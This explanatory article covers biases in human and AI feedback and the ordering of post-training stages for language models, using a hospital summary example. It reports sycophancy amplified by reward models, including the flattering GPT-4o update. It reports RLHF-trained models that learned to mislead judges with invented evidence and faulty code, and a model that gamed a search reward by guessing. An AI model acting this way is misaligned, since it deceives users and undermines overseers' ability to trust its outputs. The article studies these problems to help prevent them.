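People who compare answers often prefer the longer one, but it is hard to tell how often they are wrong to do so. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that a model had written at three levels of quality, and picked the higher-quality one 66.9 per cent of the time. Better documents also tended to be longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker document in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, and lawyers judged again. The researchers estimate that length is associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance, or 11 of the 17 percentage points. This assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. Some of those 11 points may reflect good judgement, since a legal document may be longer because it covers more.

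Other datasets show a weaker preference for longer answers. In the human comparisons collected for *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for length.

AI judges also differ in how much they favour longer answers. In tests for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's preference for them was 11.3 points stronger than people's, while Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.9 points weaker. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewarded wordiness, whereas newer ones can overcorrect and penalise it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, warns that answers may also win votes for a confident or emoji-filled style, even when the information is no better.

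Comparisons can also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Suppose a family doctor asks for a summary and mentions that the ward stopped the heart drug, when it actually doubled the dose. One draft corrects him and the other agrees with him. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that a reward model learns the relative value of agreement from pairs like this one. If labellers tend to prefer the agreeing draft, the reward model will learn the same preference, even with unlimited data.

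To measure how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's false belief, the researchers took questions in which a user stated such a belief and generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers suspect that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, because she may hold the false belief herself. They haven't tested this, but a team can easily have someone else judge the answers.

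In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update to millions of users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

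A judge who can't check an answer may reward whatever sounds right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After reinforcement learning, people approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. In one experiment on the passages, people accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41 per cent before. The models had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly, and to write faulty programs that passed people's simple tests.

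The programming result depends on a simulated judge that ran only two easy tests during training, and more time might have helped the human judges in both tasks. But a doctor who compares two summaries without rereading the letter has the same problem as those judges, because she can tell which summary is clearer but not which gives the right dose.

### Ratings and rankings

The form of the question can also change people's answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal and colleagues had 13 people rate individual answers from 1 to 7 and a separate group of 13 compare the same answers in pairs. They then checked whether the ratings implied the same winner as the comparisons:

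| Result | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods picked the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both methods gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One method gave a tie and the other picked an answer | 45.0% |
| The methods picked opposite answers | 14.2% |

The methods disagreed on about 59 per cent of pairs, mostly because one of them gave a tie. When both picked a winner, they picked the same one about two-thirds of the time. Some of the disagreement is noise, since people who compared the same pairs also often disagreed with one another.

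Ratings and comparisons also differed systematically. The researchers trained one reward model on AI ratings and another on AI comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison model and 5.0 for the ratings model. A team that tests a model with the same kind of feedback it used in training may therefore overlook a bias in that feedback.

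### Edits near the draft and faults that are easy to name

A doctor who corrects a model's draft summary starts from the content in that draft. Psychologists call the influence of such a starting point "anchoring". The experiments on corrections described earlier don't measure this effect.

The hospital could measure anchoring by giving similar doctors different drafts of the same letter to edit. Suppose one draft lists two of the patient's drugs and the other lists six, and the edited versions list three and five. If the drafts had no influence, the edited versions would list about the same number on average. Instead, the difference shrinks only from four drugs to two, so half of it remains.

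More corrections to the same drafts would not remove the remaining half of the difference. But if the model learned from the edits and then wrote new drafts, correcting those could halve the difference again. This works only for faults that the doctors notice and at least partly correct.

Critiques have a different limitation, since a teacher can mention only what she can put into words. She can easily write that the kidney test is missing, but may find it harder to explain why a complete summary is confusing. *JudgmentBench* provides some indirect evidence. Its lawyers also scored documents against lists of criteria that legal experts had written in advance. Those scores put the better document ahead only 54.2 per cent of the time, and documents of different quality tied on about three-quarters of the individual criteria. However, a fixed list differs from a free critique, and these lists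 may have been poorly suited to the differences in quality. Yang and colleagues also can't rule out that comparisons did better partly because they favoured longer documents.

Critiques can also make answers longer, because it is easier to point out what is missing than what is unnecessary. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which 90.2 per cent of the weight in scoring rubrics went to criteria that reward including something. Answers that met those criteria tended to be longer. A model trained on critiques such as "you left out the kidney test" could become wordy in the same way.

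### Why the last stage matters most

Imitation copies a bias, but optimisation can exaggerate it. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing draft 62 per cent of the time when two drafts are otherwise equally good. A model that simply imitated the winners of those pairs would agree 62 per cent of the time. A reward model would instead learn that agreement is worth half a point. Ideal preference tuning then multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, where β is again the penalty strength:

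| Share of agreeing answers before preference tuning | After, with β = 0.5 | After, with β = 0.2 | After, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 13% |
| 10% | 23% | 58% | 94% |
| 50% | 73% | 92% | 99% |

Preference tuning usually comes last, so no later stage corrects the biases it exaggerates, such as sycophancy. But optimisation doesn't always increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, and less sycophantic where it scored correction higher.

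The rows of the table show why earlier stages matter too. If good demonstrations have made answers that agree with the user rare, a moderate bias in the comparisons does little harm unless the penalty is weak. Bad demonstrations can cause a problem like a cold start. If the model's drafts almost never correct the user, even labellers who strongly prefer corrections have few chances to choose one, much as the pairs in *Value Drifts* rarely differed in the opinions they expressed.

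### Whether later feedback can repair an earlier bias

Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. Its final stage was reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The broader test asked about 500 people, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page:

| Latest stage | Supported claims in biographies | Biographies declined, out of 500 | Supported claims in the broader test |
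|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.7% | 9 | 77.9% |
| DPO | 45.7% | 200 | 76.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.8% | 229 | 78.5% |

The later stages fixed much of the problem with biographies, mainly by making the model decline more often, but they hardly changed the result of the broader test. *PRISM* (2026) also cites research showing that standard training objectives can encourage false claims both during and after SFT.

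Correcting the demonstrations themselves helped more on the broader test. Becker and colleagues started again from the pretrained OLMo model with a different, smaller set of demonstrations. When they removed facts from these demonstrations that the model couldn't recall consistently, the share of supported claims rose from 77.9 to 82.7 per cent in the broader test and from 37.3 to 47.3 per cent in biographies. The two sets of results come from different training data, and the researchers didn't test whether the two benefits would add together. But if SFT has damaged a model's knowledge, as Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest, later comparisons may teach it to say less without restoring that knowledge.

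A team can also correct a biased reward before optimising it. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting the right amount from the reward for answers that agree with the user (half a point in the example above) stops sycophancy from increasing while changing the resulting policy as little as possible. But the team needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model can agree through emphasis or omission without saying so. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that reward models rely on several misleading features at once, so penalising one can push the model towards another. A penalty on length, for example, might leave a model that is brief but overconfident.

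Later feedback is most useful when it doesn't share the earlier bias and the model still produces the better alternative often enough for a teacher to choose it. For example, if a model learned to drive too boldly from demonstrations, comparisons between two rides can correct it. But if a model has learned to persuade hurried judges, more quick comparisons by the same judges can't correct it. A doctor who consults the letter while correcting the model's drafts is more likely to succeed.

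### Checking one kind of feedback against another

Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while small trials with users went well. OpenAI released the update because of the trials and later called this the wrong decision. A team can deliberately look for such disagreements before it trains on the feedback.

Suppose the hospital worries about how frankly its summaries state a poor prognosis. It could run this check:

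1. Choose 100 letters about patients with a poor prognosis.
2. Have two doctors each summarise every letter without seeing a draft, and record whether each summary is frank or softened.
3. A few weeks later, have both doctors compare two drafts of each letter that differ only in frankness.
4. Count how often the two doctors' summaries match, how often their choices match, and how often one doctor's summary matches the other's choice.

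Let $a_s$ be the rate of agreement between the summaries and $a_c$ the rate between the choices. If both kinds of feedback reflect the same wishes and all the errors are random, the earlier formula for agreement between labellers implies that a summary and a choice should match at the rate

$$a_{sc} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \sqrt{(2a_s - 1)(2a_c - 1)}\Big)$$

If the summaries match on 82 per cent of letters and the choices on 74 per cent, this rate is about 78 per cent. Suppose the team observes only 60 per cent. With 100 letters, the uncertainty is about six percentage points, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference. A smaller gap could have a harmless cause, for example if the letters that are hard to summarise are not the ones that are hard to compare.

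The direction of the disagreement shows what to investigate. If the doctors write frank summaries but choose softened drafts, the comparisons may be rewarding comfort, or the doctors may write more bluntly than they want the model to. The check can't settle which is true, but the hospital could ask the family doctors who receive the summaries. It should ask them even if the two kinds of feedback agree, because both could share a bias.

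At Wu and colleagues' speeds, the check would take each doctor about 17 and a half hours, and the team could then use much of the feedback for training. If the family doctors want frankness, the team should teach it through the demonstrations and leave the softened drafts out of preference tuning. After that, it should offer the doctors pairs of equally frank drafts, so that their choices can't train the model to soften the prognosis.

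## Joint training, repeated rounds and the order of stages in current pipelines

A model that has learned from the doctor's summaries to state a poor prognosis frankly can stop doing so during preference tuning, even if both drafts in every pair are equally frank. Preference tuning changes the same parameters, and only the penalty for straying from the reference model limits the change. The hospital can reduce this risk by training on her summaries and comparisons together.

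### Collecting feedback and training on it

A team doesn't have to train on feedback in the order it collected it. The doctor could write summaries in January and compare drafts in March, and the team could train a fresh model on the summaries and comparisons together in April.

Bıyık and colleagues' theorem that demonstrations should come first applies only to data collection, because the order of the answers does not affect their learner's final belief. Training order matters for neural networks because each step moves the parameters towards the data used in it, so recent data usually have more influence than older data.

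The cold start justifies using some demonstrations early in training, but it doesn't justify dropping them once comparisons are introduced.

### What a later stage can undo

Suppose a single parameter, $\theta$, controls how the model writes. The loss on the demonstrations is $\theta^2$ and the loss on the comparisons is $(\theta - 2)^2$. Training on the demonstrations first brings $\theta$ to 0. Training on the comparisons afterwards moves it to 2, where the comparison loss is 0 but the demonstration loss is 4. If the stages are reversed, $\theta$ ends at 0, where the demonstration loss is 0 but the comparison loss is 4. Training on the sum of the two losses brings $\theta$ to 1, where each loss is 1.

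If the model had only one parameter, the team could reach the same compromise by stopping the second stage halfway, but with billions of parameters, the path from one optimum towards the other may never pass through a good compromise. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example in which running SFT and then DPO provably gives a worse trade-off than joint training. The paper also proposes two methods that pursue both objectives throughout training, which ended much closer to the ideal combination of losses.

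The practical damage may be small. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) classes the forgetting that Fernando and colleagues studied as low, at about 2 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. However, such a test wouldn't show whether a model had become less frank about a prognosis, so the hospital would have to repeat its own tests after each stage.

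### One reward model for both kinds of feedback

Training in strict stages can also waste information. In the usual pipeline, the reward model learns only from comparisons. Suppose the doctor's summaries always mention follow-up tests, but both drafts in every pair mention them too. The comparisons then don't teach the reward model to score follow-up tests highly, and reinforcement learning may drop them if that raises the score in some other way. Her summaries still have some influence, but only through the penalty for diverging from the SFT model.

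Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*, fit one reward model to both kinds of feedback. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024), sets out the method in detail. For a typical choice of losses, it looks for the reward function $r_\theta$ that maximises

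$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The second term is the usual one for comparisons. In the first term, $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for the reward function $r_\theta$, given the penalty for moving away from the initial model, and $w$ is the weight on demonstrations. A good reward function therefore has to explain the doctor's choices, and a model that maximises it has to write summaries like hers.

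Finding the best policy for every candidate reward function would take far too long, so the algorithm alternates between small improvements to each:

1. Improve the policy a little with reinforcement learning, using the current reward model.
2. Draw a demonstration, and have the policy write an output of its own.
3. Draw a comparison.
4. Adjust the reward model to raise the score of the demonstration relative to the policy's output, and the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.
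5. Repeat from step 1.

If the model omits follow-up tests, step 4 trains the reward model to score them higher, even though no comparison concerns them. Once the model writes like the doctor, the demonstrations and its outputs push the reward model in opposite directions by about the same amount, so the effect of the demonstrations fades. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the usual two-step procedure is a special case of this method, in which reward learning and policy learning are completely separate.

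A small example from the paper shows what joint training can correct. Suppose two summaries are equally good, so an ideal model would write each half the time. The team has 100 demonstrations, split 50 to 50, and 10 comparisons, which favour the first summary 6 to 4 by chance. After SFT, the model writes the first summary half the time. Preference tuning then multiplies its odds by 6/4, so the model writes it 60 per cent of the time. The joint method pools the evidence:

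$$\frac{50 + 6}{100 + 10} \approx 51\%$$

If the team has 10 demonstrations, split 6 to 4, and 100 comparisons, split evenly, training in stages again gives 60 per cent, while joint training gives 51. The usual pipeline adds the rewards implied by the two datasets regardless of how much data supports each.

This argument assumes that demonstrations and comparisons are equally reliable evidence of the same wishes. If the doctor writes carelessly but compares well, pooling gives her summaries too much weight unless the team lowers $w$. Training in stages may also be better if the hospital wants the model to do better than the doctor. If she wrote the better of two summaries 60 per cent of the time and preferred it in 60 per cent of comparisons, pooling would produce a model that also writes it 60 per cent of the time, while training in stages would raise the figure to 69 per cent.

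### Results of joint training

Li and colleagues tested the method on a one-billion-parameter model, using a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. They used 10,000 of the chosen answers as demonstrations. A separate reward model scored the results:

| Training method | With 5,000 comparisons | With 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Reward model from comparisons, then reinforcement learning | 0.71 | 0.90 |
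| SFT and DPO losses added together | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Full joint method | 1.17 | 1.19 |

The joint method's lead over the usual pipeline was larger when comparisons were scarce, as the theory predicts. But scores from a reward model don't show how much better people would find the answers.

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. The joint method averaged 64.8 per cent on six standard tests, compared with 63.2 for DPO and 59.5 for the starting model. More than half of its advantage over DPO came from one test, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss gave 64.3 per cent. This method is much simpler and provides most of the benefit, so a small team could start with it.

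These language models had already been through SFT, so the experiments support continuing to use demonstrations during preference tuning, but not skipping the first stage. In a test on three simulated robots, the joint method did skip that stage, starting from a random policy, and still outperformed a sequence that began with imitation. However, the demonstrations in that test showed good behaviour, while the comparisons covered only poor and mediocre behaviour. The sequence's reward model learned only from the comparisons, which put the sequence at a large disadvantage.

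Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, also train one reward model on both kinds of feedback. Their method ranks each demonstration above everything the learner has done so far. It can also use a ranking of the demonstrations, and it can use examples of bad behaviour by ranking them below the learner's attempts.

They compared it with a sequence that learned a reward from demonstrations and then refined it with comparisons. All the feedback was simulated. Each learner received two or four demonstrations and between 64 and 512 comparisons. The last column shows how the sequence's first stage did by itself, with twice as many demonstrations. The scores are the true reward, so higher is better, and the last two columns show the best of several training lengths:

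| Simulated task | Both kinds together | Demonstrations, then comparisons | Demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 5,650 | 1,540 | 1,790 |
| Grid with a cliff | 670 | 1 | 849 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −140 | −1,720 | −159 |
| Four-legged robot | 2,630 | −766 | 1,780 |

Joint training beat the sequence by a wide margin on every task, but the sequence was a weak competitor because it also did worse than demonstrations alone on every task. Brown and colleagues note that a second stage can lose information that only the demonstrations contained. This may explain the poor results, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause. The joint method also had the ranking of the demonstrations, which the sequence couldn't use. These results show that a few demonstrations can remain useful throughout training, but they are weaker evidence of how joint training compares with a well-run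 sequence.

### Why comparisons go stale

Suppose a third of the model's early drafts omit the kidney test. After training on the doctor's comparisons, the model includes the test in nearly every draft, so those comparisons are now of little further use. But the model may also have started to list every test the patient has ever had. If no early draft did this, the reward model has no evidence that the doctor would dislike it, and may give such a summary a very high score.

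Li and colleagues observed a mismatch of this kind in a small experiment on film reviews. They trained one model in stages and another jointly, each with 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons. They then used each reward model to score texts from its own trained policy. The staged reward model's scores matched the true scores poorly, while the joint model's scores matched them closely.

The direct remedy is to collect comparisons in rounds. In each round, the current model writes drafts, the doctor compares them, and the team updates the reward model and trains the policy again. Brown and colleagues ran eight rounds with an eighth of the comparisons in each, which meant 32 new comparisons per round for the running robot. They also kept the older comparisons, which can stop the reward model from forgetting faults the policy has already corrected.

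In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new drafts, but a reward model trained on old comparisons scores them. With DPO on a fixed dataset, both the drafts and the judgements are old. Only a new round collects the doctor's judgements of what the model writes now.

Demonstrations stay useful for longer, because a good summary remains good however the model changes. But both joint methods assume that a demonstration is better than the model's own output, which stops being true if the model becomes better than its demonstrators. Between rounds, the hospital could repeat Meta's comparison of written answers with the model's own, and reduce the weight on demonstrations once the model's new drafts are preferred about half the time.

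### Eight stages in Rufus-Air

Current pipelines put several stages between training on demonstrations and training on human preferences. Most of these stages use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each output succeeded, as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero.

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, document an unusually complete example from Amazon. They started with a public pretrained model with 106 billion parameters and trained it in eight stages, each beginning with the model from the stage before:

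| Stage | Source of the feedback | Result on one target test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 million public examples, many written by AI models | No figure for the pretrained model |
| Reasoning | Programs that check answers | Graduate-level science: 68.2 to 73.5 |
| Coding | Tests that run the code | Competitive programming: 68.6 to 75.9 |
| Following instructions | Programs and an AI judge | Long conversations: 31.1 to 55.8 |
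| Using tools | Programs that check what the tools changed | Multi-step tool tasks: 35.0 to 42.8 |
| Working in a terminal | Tests that run at the end of the task | Software repairs: 65.6 to 67.8 |
| Searching the web | An AI judge with the known answer | Hard-to-find facts: 34.2 to 37.2 |
| Preference tuning | A public reward model | Creative writing: 38.6 to 53.0 |

The last stage used no new human judgements. People's preferences entered this pipeline last, even though the reward model that represents them dated from 2025 and some of the first-stage demonstrations came from datasets published in 2026.

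Chang and colleagues ordered their stages so that later skills build on earlier ones and the rewards that are hardest to cheat come first. They put preference tuning last to limit the model's exposure to a reward model, whose mistakes a model can easily learn to exploit. They made an exception for instruction following, which comes early even though it uses an AI judge. The model could already do most of what this stage required, so they expected it to have few chances to cheat, and they saw no serious cheating.

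The argument about exposure has a weakness, because a stage is the same length wherever it comes. If preference tuning comes last, no later stage can build on any tricks the model learns in it, but no later stage can remove them either. Chang and colleagues guarded against one known trick by penalising overlong answers.

They acknowledge that their order doesn't protect what earlier stages taught, but they saw little lasting damage. The science score fell after the coding stage but ended at 75.6, above its level after the reasoning stage. The software repair score returned to 65.6 by the end, so the gain from the terminal stage disappeared. Nobody measured that score between the last two stages, so we can't tell which one caused the drop.

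Chang and colleagues report a direct test of only one part of the order. Training the model to follow instructions worked better after the reasoning stage than straight after SFT, especially for complex instructions, perhaps because the model had learned to think through the requirements first. They give no figures for this comparison. They describe the overall order as "one that worked, not one shown to be optimal", and say that earlier experiments and the computing budget shaped it. They didn't try training separate specialist models and then combining them.

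### Verifiable tasks before behaviour in ZAYA1-8B

Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe a much smaller model from the company Zyphra. After SFT, it goes through four stages of reinforcement learning:

1. A warm-up on mathematics and puzzles.
2. A set of 400 kinds of task whose difficulty adapts to the model.
3. Mathematics and programming, including practice at combining several of its own attempts into a better answer.
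4. A short stage on chat style, following instructions and human preferences.

They describe the last stage as light polishing that isn't meant to improve mathematics or programming. Their main comparison with larger models uses the version from before this stage, so it can't show whether the polishing reduced reasoning ability. A team that copies this order should test the model before and after the final stage.

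For ZAYA1-8B, Washbourne and colleagues also moved some demonstrations much earlier, including long worked solutions in every phase of pretraining. They did this because earlier research suggested that it brings gains that later training can't recover. Many of the solutions were too long for the model's early training, so the team cut the end of the reasoning and kept the final answer.

Both recipes use demonstrations first and preferences last, with most of the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in between. This order suits models that have to solve problems with known answers. The hospital has few checkable tasks. A program can count sentences and confirm that a summary contains the right dose, but it can't check whether the summary is clear.

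### Where people's time goes now

Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation. AI models had written many of their demonstrations. Programs, AI judges and a reward model scored the outputs. People still made decisions that affected thousands of examples at once.

Some of this work was writing requirements. For the instruction-following stage, people wrote simple constraints by hand, such as a length limit. An AI model combined and varied these to produce 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints each, and wrote a program to check each constraint. Another 13,000 examples were conversations, each with a rubric, a list of conditions that a good answer has to meet. Programs checked some of the conditions and an AI judge checked the rest. The model being trained earned a reward only if its answer met all of them.

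The choice of conditions strongly affected the model's answers. When the rubrics contained only what an answer must do, the final answers became shorter during training. When the team added desirable but optional points, at about ten conditions per example, the model wrote long, repetitive answers that tried to cover everything. This fits earlier evidence that critiques and scoring criteria can reward length. Anthropic's written principles for *Constitutional AI* were similar to these rubrics but more general, since each principle applied to many answers.

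Teams also have to find tasks of the right difficulty. For web search, Chang and colleagues began with 36,614 questions. They removed those the model could answer without searching, then had it attempt each remaining question eight times. It answered 31 per cent correctly every time and 16 per cent incorrectly every time, and it could learn nothing from either set under their training method. They kept only the questions it answered correctly one to three times, which left about 2,200. A program can do this filtering, but people often have to supply the hard questions and confirm the answers. For example, in the verified version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test with 2,500 questions from experts, only 668 questions count as correct as written.

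The remaining work is checking whether the automatic feedback rewards the right thing. In the search stage, the model earned a small bonus for putting its answer in the required format. It learned to collect this by guessing without searching, so the team removed the bonus and then required at least two successful uses of a tool. A model could still make two pointless searches and answer from memory, so the team kept inspecting its search records.

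The hospital could divide its doctor's time in a similar way. For each letter, she could write a rubric listing the two or three points a summary must include, such as "The family doctor must repeat the kidney test in two weeks." If this takes her two minutes after reading the letter, 200 rubrics would take 15 hours, and an AI judge could use them to score any number of drafts. Writing 200 summaries would take nearly 22 hours.

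She would then need to check the judge. If she read 50 of the drafts it had approved and found no mistakes, the team could be fairly confident that fewer than about 6 per cent of approved drafts were faulty. She should look especially for summaries that satisfy the rubric but are useless, such as ones that list every test in the patient's history. A rubric can't include faults she didn't anticipate, so she should also keep comparing new drafts in each round.
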